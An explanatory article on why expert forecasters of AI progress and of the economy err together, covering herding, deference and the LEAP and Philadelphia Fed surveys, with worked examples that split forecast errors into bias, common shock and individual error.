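# Shared errors and copied views in expert forecasts of AI progress

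## Why forecasters can all be wrong together

In expert forecasts of AI progress, people who build or study AI predict, with numbers and dates, what it will be able to do or how widely people will use it. Research groups collect these forecasts by survey and usually publish the median. Economists have worked this way for much longer. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers growth, inflation and similar quantities every quarter, goes back to 1968. Forecasters in both fields often err in the same direction, and how much to trust their agreement next time depends on why they do.

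Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is a forecast panel, a survey that repeatedly records forecasts from the same identified people so that researchers can follow each person. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how its 339 experts were recruited, among them highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. In spring 2026 the institute asked in which year most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly an AI system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert answered 2050, on the condition that it happens before 2100. The panel's superforecasters, people with outstanding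 records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Those dates are close, and Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Although the groups' middle forecasts are similar, individual experts differ a good deal. Disagreement between experts makes up about half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty makes up the rest.

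The three hundred people on such a panel may be repeating a few pieces of evidence rather than each contributing their own. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke suspected something similar about the dates that people concerned with AI risk give for advanced AI. Clarke thought few of them had worked out a date for themselves, so everyone might be treating everyone else's view as independent when all of the views came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke had not measured this.

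### What a forecast error is made of

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Suppose three housemates, Ana, Ben and Carla, drive to work together, and every evening each writes down how many minutes the next morning's drive will take. The quantity they forecast, driving time, is the series. Tuesday's drive is a target, which is a dated outcome. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date of its target, in this case one night. For Tuesday, Ana forecasts 28 minutes, Ben 35 and Carla 39. The drive takes 50 minutes, so their errors are 22, 15 and 11. The consensus is the mean or median forecast of the panel. Here it is the mean, 34, so its error is 16.

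Part of each error is not specific to Tuesday. Ana is optimistic about traffic, and over many months her forecasts have been 4 minutes too low on average. Ben's have been about right, and Carla's have been 4 minutes too high. This average error is bias, the part of a forecaster's error that stays the same from target to target. Without bias, the three errors are 18, 15 and 15 minutes. Their average, 16 minutes, is the common shock, the part of the error that all forecasters of the same target at the same horizon share. The rest is individual error, which is 2 minutes for Ana and 1 minute in the opposite direction for both Ben and Carla.

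With three hundred housemates, the individual errors would mostly cancel in the mean, but the consensus would still miss by about 16 minutes, because adding people does not reduce a common shock. It does not reduce bias either if everyone leans the same way. Three optimists would all guess too low every morning, and a newcomer who saw only Tuesday could not separate their optimism from that day's traffic.

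The word "shock" suggests something sudden, but the definition requires only that the forecasters share the error.

### How they come to share it

Forecasters can all be wrong together because of an event that none of them could have foreseen, such as the release of a new AI model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The record stood at 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. That one release accounted for most of the growth that the experts and superforecasters expected by December, and it slightly exceeded the public's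 forecast.

It is debatable whether a better panel would have predicted this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results had already outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts in the previous year's surveys. Repeated errors in the same direction begin to suggest bias.

If a town announces roadworks for Wednesday and the crew starts a day early, three housemates who relied on the notice will all be wrong about the start date. Forecasters in any field also read much of the same material. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, point out that headlines and newspaper articles give everyone the same baseline expectation, which each forecaster then adjusts using private information. The baseline usually points in the right direction, but when it doesn't,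 it misleads all the forecasters at once.

Many forecasters can rely on the same piece of evidence, as one LEAP question shows. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which one had then been solved. *Wave 2* (2025) found that panelists with high forecasts frequently cited a single statement by the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which later reports identified as Navier–Stokes. Panelists with low forecasts mostly left the statement out or dismissed it as company talk. The statement was one piece of evidence however many panelists cited it, so any flaw in it would push all their forecasts off in the same direction.

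The questionnaire can also cause shared errors. If three housemates estimate time on the road and the person timing the trip includes parking, all three estimates will be too low. LEAP has had two such problems. In one, a question about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI gave panelists a starting figure of 2 percent. That figure came from an early draft of a study whose later version supports a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1 percent. Panelists who built their forecasts up from 2 percent probably all started too low by the same amount.

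The wording of a question also caused trouble. The institute wanted a question that it could score later, so it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress at length and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick each description in 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, and the white paper at first presented this as the experts' own probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far the two can differ. A forecaster might put the chance of rapid progress at 23 percent, and expect the panel to pick "rapid" nine times in ten if progress is rapid and two times in ten if it is not. That forecaster should put the chance of the panel picking "rapid" at 36 percent. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question. The institute corrected its text and reasonably replied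 that its main findings rest on much more than this one item. Still, if most panelists misread the question the same way, their answers will be wrong together in 2030, even if AI progress brings no surprises and no panelist saw another's answer.

The last possibility is that Ben and Carla saw Ana's number before they wrote their own.

### Two kinds of copying

Suppose Ben has heard something about roadworks and privately expects 45 minutes. He sees 28 and 39 on the other slips and writes 35 to avoid looking silly. This is herding, which means reporting a forecast closer to other people's than one's own best estimate is. Now suppose Ben has no view about traffic and thinks the other two know the road better. He settles on 35 and believes it. This is deference, which means forming one's own best estimate mainly from other people's forecasts and reporting it honestly. Ben's slip reads 35 in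 both cases. Where the distinction doesn't matter, "copying" covers both.

Deference is easy to find in discussions of AI. Clarke gives the example of a person who defers to the researcher Ajeya Cotra "because she seems to have thought the most about it". This is sensible and may well improve the person's forecast. The harm comes when a reader counts Cotra's opinion once for Cotra and again for each person who adopted it. People may also defer without noticing. One commenter under Clarke's post observed that someone who hears a technical argument for a particular date may believe they are weighing the argument when they are mostly taking the speaker's word.

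Deference is also hard to separate from shared information. When LEAP asked about AI's share of US electricity use, many panelists started from published projections, such as the Boston Consulting Group's projection that data centers would use 7.5 percent in 2030. The consultants had facts that the panelists lacked, but they published a forecast, and panelists who stayed close to it would share any error in it.

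Economists do not all define "herding" this strictly. Meade and Driver (2023), in *Differing behaviours of forecasters of UK GDP growth*, compared the definitions in ten studies and found no agreed one; some authors count any movement toward the consensus. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, use a definition closer to the strict one, in which forecasters herd only when they deliberately depart from their best private forecasts. They warn that forecasts can cluster without herding because forecasters see the same data and use similar techniques.

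### Why report a number one doesn't believe

The simplest motive for herding is to protect one's reputation, since a bad forecast does less damage when everyone else's was also bad. Marinovic and colleagues describe a subtler pull toward the consensus that affects even forecasters who have good private information and want people to know they have it.

In the car example, everyone expects a 35-minute drive, but Carla has a tip from a cousin in the highways office that points to 55. She trusts the tip about as much as the general expectation, so her honest forecast is 45. The others know how she weighs the two, so they can work back from 45 to a tip of 55, and the next day they will judge her source by comparing that tip with the actual time. Carla expects the drive to take 45 minutes, which would make her source look ten minutes off. If she forecasts 40 instead, the others will infer a tip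 of 45, which matches the time she expects. So she shades her forecast toward the general expectation to look better informed than she is. In the full model, the listeners see through this, and they can then trust such a forecaster only for the direction of the private news, not its size.

Competing for publicity leads instead to anti-herding, which means reporting a forecast further from other people's than one's own best estimate. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled forecasters who all have the same information and whose employers value both accuracy and press attention. Forecasters who name the right figure share the attention, so each gets more if fewer people chose it. Everyone would report the same number if employers valued only accuracy, but if they valued only attention, a fifth of the forecasters would choose a figure that everyone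 gave a one-in-five chance. A panel's forecasts can therefore differ widely even when its members agree completely about the odds.

Laster and colleagues then studied twenty years of growth forecasts in Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly newsletter that publishes dozens of economists' predictions. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations stayed closest to the consensus, while independent forecasters, who gain most from being noticed, differed from it most. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasts in Business Week's annual survey became more radical and less accurate as forecasters grew older and more established.

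*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, contradicts Lamont's result with data from the bank's own survey and attributes the conflict to a difference in method between the two surveys. The bank's respondents are anonymous, which may discourage strategic reporting, as Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) note in *Surveys of Professionals*. More recently, Gemmi and Valchev found in *Biased Surveys* that professional forecasters react too strongly to private information and too weakly to public information, and that this pattern disappears in forecasts made without strategic incentives. This is what one would expect if forecasters were trying to stand apart from one another.

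Forecasters may have reasons other than vanity for anti-herding, or moving their stated forecasts away from those of others. In the comments on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, one AI forecaster explains that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to the view he held before taking other experts into account, "to avoid deference cascades". He does this so that people won't count the other experts' opinions twice.

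### Why the average error looks the same

The simplest way to check a panel is to pool its forecasts, treating them as one sample regardless of who made them, for which target, or how far ahead. For Tuesday's drive, the average error is 16 minutes whether the water main burst, the notice was wrong, the stopwatch included parking, or Ben looked at the other slips. The calculation uses only the forecasts and the outcome, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

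Herding can change every forecast without changing the average. If each housemate moves halfway toward the mean before handing in the slip, the guesses of 28, 35 and 39 become 31, 34.5 and 36.5. The mean is still 34 and the average error is still 16.

A shared error doesn't show that forecasters copied one another, because people working alone from the same data can all make the same mistake. In the autumn of 2000, none of the 50 Blue Chip forecasters saw the 2001 recession coming. A commentator in The American Prospect's *Economists Expect Stronger Fourth Quarter* thought the obvious explanation was that forecasters keep their numbers in line with everyone else's instead of making independent assessments. They may have done so that autumn, but Laster and colleagues found that many contributors to this survey departed from its consensus substantially and regularly.

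The spread of the forecasts is also a weak clue, because shared information produces a tight cluster without any copying, and forecasters who agree may publish different forecasts to get publicity. Readers who want to know how much to trust a panel's date for an AI milestone therefore need more than its average and spread. They also need to know how much of the experts' error is shared, and what in the record of who forecast what, how far ahead, and how each person later revised it would show copying.

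## Choose a survey that follows the same forecasters over time

To measure the shared part of a panel's error, you need every individual forecast, labelled by forecaster, from people who forecast often enough for their habits to show. Ana's optimism about traffic was noticeable only because she wrote down a time every evening for months. Some well-known surveys of AI experts don't provide such a record, even though hundreds or thousands of people answered them. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has one that goes back more than fifty years, and most of the outcomes are known, so it is a good place to learn the method before trying it on AI.

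### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, ran the first round of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in the last quarter of 1968. By early 1990 their interest had faded, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a regional branch of the US central bank, took over. One round from the period in between was missing, and the bank filled the gap by asking forecasters for printed copies of their predictions from that time (Croushore and Stark, 2019, *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*). Only nine people replied, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021), so the consensus for that quarter rests on far fewer forecasts than usual.

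The Philadelphia Fed sends out its questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP. According to the bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the deadline is about ten days later, and the results are published about three days after that. Most panelists reply in the last few days, but the bank doesn't record when each of them decided on a forecast. The monthly jobs report usually comes out while the survey is open, so a panelist who finished early may not have seen it.

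Each panelist forecasts the current quarter and the four after it, which gives five horizons. The form also has a space for the quarter that has just ended, so the data files hold six quarterly columns for each series. Panelists already know the government's figure for that quarter, and nearly all of them repeat it. Counting this column as a sixth horizon makes the panel look more accurate than it is.

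The survey began with ten economic series and now has more than twenty, including consumer price inflation, added in 1981, and payroll employment, added in 2003. Each panelist keeps the same identification number across series and rounds, and anyone can download their individual answers. The bank thanks many of the panelists by name in its reports but never links a name to a forecast. Croushore and Stark explain that this rule is meant to discourage publicity-seeking.

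The Philadelphia Fed's *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers* describes two weaknesses in the numbers. Some numbers from the early rounds disappear for years and then reappear, which suggests that the organisers reassigned them to different people. The records that would settle this no longer exist, but a cautious user can treat anyone who returns after a long gap as a new forecaster. The second weakness is that when a panelist changes jobs, the number stays with the firm if the forecast seems to belong more to the firm than to the person. A bias that persists for twenty years may therefore come from a bank's economic model rather than from any one economist.

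The panel is small, averaging about 40 people since 1990. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 37 respondents, and its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 32. Clements and colleagues point out that people also join, leave and skip rounds, which can distort comparisons between forecasters. An economist who missed the spring 2020 round, when the pandemic threw off everyone's forecasts, will look more skilled than colleagues who took part.

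### Four labels on every forecast

Every answer in the survey needs four labels: forecaster, target, horizon and series. The table gives some answers from an invented panelist, number 500.

| Forecaster | Survey round | Target | Horizon | Series | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 | 2 quarters | Unemployment | 4.6% |
| 500 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | 1 quarter | Unemployment | 4.5% |
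| 500 | Q3 2026 | Q3 2026 | 0 quarters | Unemployment | 4.2% |
| 500 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 | 1 quarter | Unemployment | 4.3% |
| 500 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 | 1 quarter | Inflation | 2.6% |

The top three rows have the same target, so the changes from one to the next are this panelist's revisions, first down 0.1 points and then down 0.3. The last two rows differ only in series. The survey round needs no separate label because the target and horizon together determine it.

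Repeated rounds are essential for separating the effect of looking further ahead from the effect of an unusual quarter. In the third-quarter round, panelist 500's two unemployment forecasts cover different quarters and look different distances ahead. If the fourth-quarter forecast turns out worse, either difference could be the reason. The second-quarter round helps to separate them because it contains a forecast of the third quarter that was also made one quarter ahead.

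The layout also shows that a large number of forecasts may contain little information. With 32 panelists and five horizons, one round yields up to 160 forecasts of unemployment. They cover only five quarters, and a recession would throw off the forecasts for most of those quarters at once. Asking another thousand economists would add five thousand forecasts of the same five quarters.

Measuring an error also requires an outcome to compare the forecast with, and a careless choice of outcome creates a common shock that no forecaster caused. The government revises its GDP figures, and Clements and colleagues note that nobody tells the panelists which version to predict. Suppose the first estimate of growth is 2.0 percent and a later one is 2.6. Switching from the first to the later estimate raises every panelist's error for that quarter by the same 0.6 points. It is sensible to use one version,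 such as the first estimate, for every quarter. The bank keeps the old figures in a separate data set for this purpose.

Changes in units can cause larger errors. The bank records each forecast of the level of real GDP in the prices of the government's base year at the time, and it does not convert old forecasts when the base year changes. In mid-2013 the base year moved from 2005 to 2009. Every forecast from that spring would look far too low, by roughly the same proportion, if compared with an outcome in 2009 prices. Using growth rates calculated within each round avoids the problem.

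### The same design with names attached

*Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, the monthly newsletter whose forecasters Laster and colleagues studied, also follows the same participants over time, but it names them. The August 2023 issue (Wolters Kluwer, 2023) lists 48 organisations, including Goldman Sachs, Ford and Georgia State University, with their forecasts of 16 economic quantities for 2023 and 2024. An H marks the highest forecast of each quantity and an L the lowest. Barclays gave the lowest forecast of 2023 growth, 1.3 percent, when the average was 2.0 percent. Asterisks show how many times an organisation has won the newsletter's annual accuracy award.

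Because every issue covers the current year and the next, an organisation can forecast the same year's growth up to 24 times, which is useful for studying how forecasters respond to one another. But the newsletter prints its quarterly forecasts only as averages, and readers must pay to see individual forecasts. Forecasts are also listed by organisation, so the economist making them may change without any sign in the data.

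Participants in both surveys can see the previous consensus, because the Philadelphia Fed prints the previous round's medians beside the new ones and the newsletter prints the previous month's average. Neither survey shows participants the current answers before they reply, though economists can still talk to each other. A test for copying should therefore compare each forecast with the last published consensus, which the forecaster could have known, as well as with the consensus of the same round.

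Forecasters can move toward that consensus, or all move together, without copying each other. Between July and August 2023, 44 of the 48 organisations raised their forecast of that year's growth. The government had just reported second-quarter growth of 2.4 percent, but the panel had expected 1.3 percent. That news could explain all of the increases.

### AI surveys in the same layout

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a large survey of AI researchers, run in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (AI Impacts, 2024). Many of its questions repeat, but the organisers draw a fresh sample of researchers each time. If the typical answer moves by ten years between two rounds, researchers may have changed their minds, or the new sample may have held different views from the start. The data do not link any researcher's 2022 answer to the same researcher's 2023 answer. Many of the outcomes the survey asks about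 are also decades away.

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, including forecasts of the scores that AI systems would reach on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The outcomes came quickly, and the panel is large enough that its shared error on each test is easy to measure. But each series has only one target, so an analyst can't tell whether forecasters habitually underestimate AI or were just surprised that year. Treating each test as a separate target helps less than it seems to, because one strong new model can raise scores on several tests at once.

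The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and forecast again. The organisers could therefore compare each person's forecasts before and after discussion, which is valuable for studying deference. The tournament is much less useful for splitting errors, because the rounds all took place within a few months and most of the questions concerned 2030, 2050 or 2100, with only a few due as early as 2024.

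LEAP comes closest to the economists' design. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a survey planned to run for three years. The institute calls it monthly, but the eighth wave closed in May 2026, eleven months after the start, so waves have come closer to every six weeks. Some experts skip waves, and the second wave drew 277 of them, about four in five of the panel.

LEAP's weak point so far is that it rarely repeats questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the eighth wave was the first to return to a question from the first wave, on how AI will affect human society by 2040. Researchers can now see how panelists revised their answers, but the outcome is fourteen years off. The other waves are still useful. If one panelist expects faster progress than the rest on mathematics, electricity use and self-driving cars, that looks like a lasting tendency,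 even though none of those questions was repeated. Judging whether that tendency is a bias requires outcomes, and some near-term ones are arriving.

Some LEAP questions, such as those about "rapid progress" and artificial general intelligence, can never reveal a shared error because the panel's own votes decide the outcome. If panelists share a mistaken view of AI in 2030, they will vote according to it, and their forecasts of the vote may look excellent. Questions resolved by outside evidence, such as METR's measurements, don't have this flaw.

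The timing of LEAP's publications helps anyone looking for copying. The institute released its first results on 10 November 2025, after three waves had finished, so panelists in those waves had no published LEAP median to copy, while panelists who answered later could have read one. The institute has also turned common free-text answers from one wave into questions in the next, and panelists may infer from those questions which possibilities their colleagues take seriously.

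| Survey | Can one follow individuals? | Do questions repeat? | When do outcomes arrive? | Earlier answers that respondents can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Yes, by number | Every quarter | From about three months | Last quarter's medians |
| Blue Chip Economic Indicators | Yes, by organisation name | Every month | Within about a year for the current year's figures | Last month's average |
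| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | No, new sample each time | Yes, to different people | Often after decades | Published results of earlier surveys |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Yes, for a few months in 2022 | Yes, before and after discussion | A few in 2024, most much later | Teammates' forecasts and arguments |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Only across questions in one round | No | End of 2025 | None, with only one round |
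| LEAP | Yes | Rarely up to the eighth wave | Some within a year | Published results since November 2025 |

Even a survey that does well in every column is useless for this purpose if the organisers release only medians, because a median doesn't show who gave which answer. The Philadelphia Fed's file is free and open to everyone. For an AI survey, the first step is to ask the organisers for a file with one row per answer and a code for each person.

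Splitting a panel's errors requires a survey with repeated answers from the same people, several targets with known outcomes in the same series, and a file of individual answers. The two economic surveys meet all three requirements, although Blue Chip charges for the file. Up to its eighth wave, LEAP did not meet the second, and it will do so only if the institute keeps asking about the same near-term series every year as the outcomes come in.

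## Split forecast errors into bias, common shock and individual error

Once every forecast carries its four labels, a researcher can do for a whole survey what the housemates' example did for one Tuesday. Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, worked out the method and applied it to Blue Chip forecasts from July 1976 to May 1992. They wrote the error of forecaster i, for target t at horizon h, as a sum:

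error(i, t, h) = bias(i, h) + common shock(t, h) + individual error(i, t, h)

The letters in brackets show what each part can vary with.

The bias term depends on the forecast horizon, h, because some forecasting habits produce larger errors further ahead. Suppose a quantity rises by 2 points every quarter and a forecaster always predicts that it will stay at its latest value. The forecasts will be 2 points too low one quarter ahead and 8 points too low four quarters ahead. *Analyzing Three-Dimensional Panel Data of Forecasts* (Lahiri, Davies and Sheng, 2010) derives a general version of this result, in which a forecaster who fully adapts to each new figure is equivalent to one whose bias grows linearly with the horizon.

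Real forecasters' average errors grow in this way. *Properties of Macroeconomic Forecast Errors* (Harvey and Newbold, 2000) covers members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters who made at least thirty forecasts between 1981 and 1997. Their inflation forecasts were off in the same direction by an average of 0.5 points one quarter ahead and 0.9 points four quarters ahead. The consensus was off by almost the same amounts, so averaging the panel's forecasts did not help.

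### What the model assumes

Any set of forecast errors can be written as the sum of a bias, a common shock and an individual error, so the split is informative only with assumptions about the parts. Davies and Lahiri assume that each forecaster's bias stays constant over the sample and that a common shock shifts everyone's error by the same amount. They also assume that individual errors average zero over time and are unrelated to the shocks, to other people's individual errors, and to the same person's individual errors for other targets and horizons.

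These assumptions can all fail. Economists who learn from their mistakes become less biased. A bank economist who notices trouble among borrowers before a crash avoids part of the common shock. Someone who in spring expects a recession usually still expects it in summer, so one person's individual errors at neighbouring horizons are probably more alike than in the model.

Two panelists who buy the same commercial forecasting model will share errors that the rest of the panel does not. A researcher can look for this by correlating panelists' individual errors, which remain after bias and the common shock are removed. These errors must sum to zero across the panel for each target, so any two panelists' errors tend to be slightly negatively correlated. A clearly positive correlation suggests that the two share a source of error.

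The model also needs an assumption about the average common shock. Adding 10 to every bias and subtracting 10 from every common shock would leave all the errors unchanged, so the errors alone can't show which version is right. The usual assumption is that the shocks average zero over the targets in the sample. That is reasonable for sixty quarters of ordinary ups and downs. But with only a handful of targets, the shocks may well have gone mostly one way, and the estimated bias would then include their average.

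With this rule, the three parts can be estimated by averaging and subtracting. A forecaster's bias at each horizon is their average error over all targets. The common shock for each target and horizon is the average, over all forecasters, of the errors that remain after subtracting each forecaster's bias. The individual error is what remains after subtracting both the bias and the common shock.

### Twelve errors split by hand

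Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, predict the unemployment rate one quarter ahead, for four quarters. The table gives their errors in tenths of a percentage point.

| Forecaster | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Bias (row average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

A's forecasts are too low by 1 on average, and C's are too high by 1. Subtracting each person's bias gives the next table, in which the column averages are the common shocks.

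| Forecaster | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Common shock | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |

Subtracting the shocks leaves the individual errors, which are 1, −1, 0 and 0 for A; −1, 0, 1 and 0 for B; and 0, 1, −1 and 0 for C. A's error of 5 on the first target is therefore the sum of a bias of 1, a shock of 3 and an individual error of 1. On the second target, all three forecasters had an error of −1, equal to the shock. B had no bias or individual error on that target, while A's bias and individual error cancelled out, as did C's.

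The twelve errors average 0 only because A and C are biased in opposite directions, so that average does not show that everyone on the panel is unbiased.

Squaring the errors keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling. The twelve squared errors add up to 104. The common shocks account for 90 of this, since their squares (9, 1, 4 and 16) each count once for each of the three forecasters. The biases account for 8 and the individual errors for 6. About 87 percent of this panel's squared error therefore comes from common shocks, but this percentage cannot show whether the forecasters copied one another.

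The 87 percent is slightly too high, because averaging three people leaves some of their individual error in the estimated shocks. The individual errors have a variance of 1, which is their sum of squares, 6, divided by 6. The divisor is 6 rather than 12 because estimating the three biases and four shocks uses up half of the 12 degrees of freedom. The four estimated shocks have a variance of 10, which includes a third of the individual variance, so the corrected variance of the common shock is about 9.67. With forty forecasters, the correction would be a fortieth of the individual variance, which is small enough to ignore.

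### How far to trust the average error

A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if the exercise were repeated with new quarters. Taking the four target averages (3, −1, 2 and −4) as the data gives a standard error of 1.58. The textbook formula for twelve unrelated errors gives 0.89, but it doesn't fit this table because each shock affected three people's forecasts. The variances from the split give the same result as the target averages. The shock variance of 9.67 divided by four targets, plus the individual variance of 1 divided by twelve forecasts, is 2.5, and its square root is 1.58.

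The choice of standard error can change the conclusion. If every forecast had been 2 lower, the average error would have been 2 instead of 0. That is 2.25 standard errors from zero under the textbook formula, and most researchers would report that the panel leans low. With the correct standard error, it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance. With 300 forecasters, the correct standard error would fall only from 1.58 to 1.55.

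Differences between forecasters' biases are much easier to measure than the biases themselves. A and C faced the same four shocks, so the shocks cancel when one compares their errors. Their biases differ by 2, with a standard error of 0.71, whereas the standard error of A's own bias is 1.63. A short record can therefore show which forecasters are more optimistic than others without showing whether the whole panel is too optimistic.

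### How shocks accumulate with the horizon

A forecast for next year misses eleven more months of news than a forecast for next month, so Davies and Lahiri model the common shock as the sum of everything unexpected that happens between the forecast and the outcome.

Suppose each quarter brings news with a variance of 1, and individual errors also have a variance of 1. One person forecasts the unemployment rate for the third quarter of 2026 at the end of March 2026, two quarters ahead. That person misses the news of the second and third quarters, so the forecast error has a variance of 2 + 1 = 3. Another person forecast the same rate at the end of September 2025, four quarters ahead, with an error variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Both missed the news of the second and third quarters, so their errors have a covariance of 2. The correlation is 2 divided by the square root of 3 × 5, or 0.52.

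The same counting works for any pair of forecasts. The table assumes that a piece of news moves unemployment by the same amount in every later quarter.

| Forecasts by two different people | Quarters of news that both missed | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same target, both 4 quarters ahead | 4 | 0.80 |
| Same target, both 2 quarters ahead | 2 | 0.67 |
| Same target, one 2 and one 4 quarters ahead | 2 | 0.52 |
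| Third and fourth quarter of one year, both 2 quarters ahead | 1 | 0.33 |
| Third quarters of two different years, both 2 quarters ahead | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that forecasters make more similar errors at long horizons, because there is more news for all of them to miss. The fourth row shows that neighbouring targets are not independent tests either.

Harvey and Newbold's figures give a rough check on the assumption. If news accumulates evenly and individual errors are small, the variance should be four times as large four quarters ahead as one quarter ahead, so the typical error should double. The standard deviation of the errors did roughly double for unemployment, from about 0.5 to 1 point, and for the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, from about 1 to 2 points. But for quarterly inflation and GDP growth, it stayed at roughly 2 to 3 points at every horizon. One likely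 reason is that a surprise this spring can change the level of GDP for years but may have little effect on how fast it grows next winter. For series like these, estimating a separate shock variance at each horizon is safer than assuming that shocks add up.

### From eight million covariances to 41 variances

To calculate correct standard errors, a researcher needs to know how every error in the survey relates to every other. A survey with 40 forecasters, 20 targets and five horizons produces 4,000 errors, which form nearly eight million pairs. Each pair has its own covariance, and 4,000 errors are too few to estimate them all.

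Under the model, all those covariances follow from 41 numbers, which are the variance of one quarter's news and the variance of each of the 40 forecasters' individual errors. With N forecasters, there are N + 1 of these numbers. The covariance of two forecasters' errors is the variance of one quarter's news multiplied by the number of quarters of news that both missed.

All 41 numbers come from the split. The variance of a forecaster's individual errors is the average of their squares. The variance of the news is the average, over all common shocks, of the squared shock divided by the number of quarters in its horizon.

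Treating forecast errors as unrelated can make the standard error far too small. Suppose forty people each forecast the same quarter's unemployment rate one, two, three, four and five quarters ahead, again with unit variances. The formula for unrelated errors gives the average of their 200 errors a standard error of 0.14. The correct figure is 1.48, more than ten times as large, because every forecast missed the final quarter's news and most missed earlier news too.

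Skipped rounds also distort the simple averages. If A had missed the fourth target in the worked table, A's average error would have been 2.3 instead of 1. Estimating the biases and shocks together by least squares corrects this, because it compares each person with others who faced the same targets. For the worked table, this gives A a bias of exactly 1 even without the fourth answer. *A general framework for analyzing multi-dimensional panel data of survey forecasts*, a dissertation that develops the model, includes a procedure for answers that are missing at random. When panelists skip questions because they feel unsure, their answers are not missing at random, and no adjustment of this kind fully corrects for that.

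One quarter's news can be measured without knowing the outcome. It is the difference between the shock four quarters ahead and the shock three quarters ahead. Subtracting one from the other cancels the outcome and leaves only the panel's average revision, apart from any change in bias between the two horizons. Davies and Lahiri could therefore measure each month's shock before the outcome was known and without worrying about later corrections to the data. *Measures of Macroeconomic Shocks and Uncertainty for Asia-Pacific Economies* (Claus and Krippner, 2026) uses changes in average forecasts in a similar way for 14 economies. *Perceived shocks and impulse responses* (2024) uses a more flexible method that lets the effect of a shock vary over time instead of fixing it in advance.

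### Adding the series

A survey that asks about several quantities needs one more label. With k for the series, the model becomes:

error(i, t, h, k) = bias(i, h, k) + common shock(t, h, k) + individual error(i, t, h, k)

The same steps apply to each series separately. Biases should have their own k because a forecaster who is too gloomy about growth may be accurate about inflation. Comparing series also requires a common scale, which we get by dividing each error by the typical size of errors in its series, since an error of 2 points is very large for unemployment but ordinary for quarterly growth.

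Forecast errors on different series can be correlated, so ten series may not provide ten independent tests of a panel. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the economists whom the Wall Street Journal surveys twice a year. Errors in forecasting the Treasury bill rate and the long-term Treasury bond rate had a correlation of 0.66, so an unexpected rise in one usually came with an unexpected rise in the other. Errors on the dollar-yen exchange rate were almost unrelated to errors on either interest rate.

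When the errors of two series are equally large and have a correlation of 0.66, their average has 83 percent of the variance of one alone, compared with 50 percent if they were uncorrelated. The second interest rate therefore adds little information about how far the panel can go wrong, while the exchange rate adds a good deal. Researchers can see this by comparing the common shocks of each pair of series. It also helps to compare the individual errors, because a panelist who wrongly expects a recession will usually miss on growth, unemployment and interest rates.

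### The dispute over pooling

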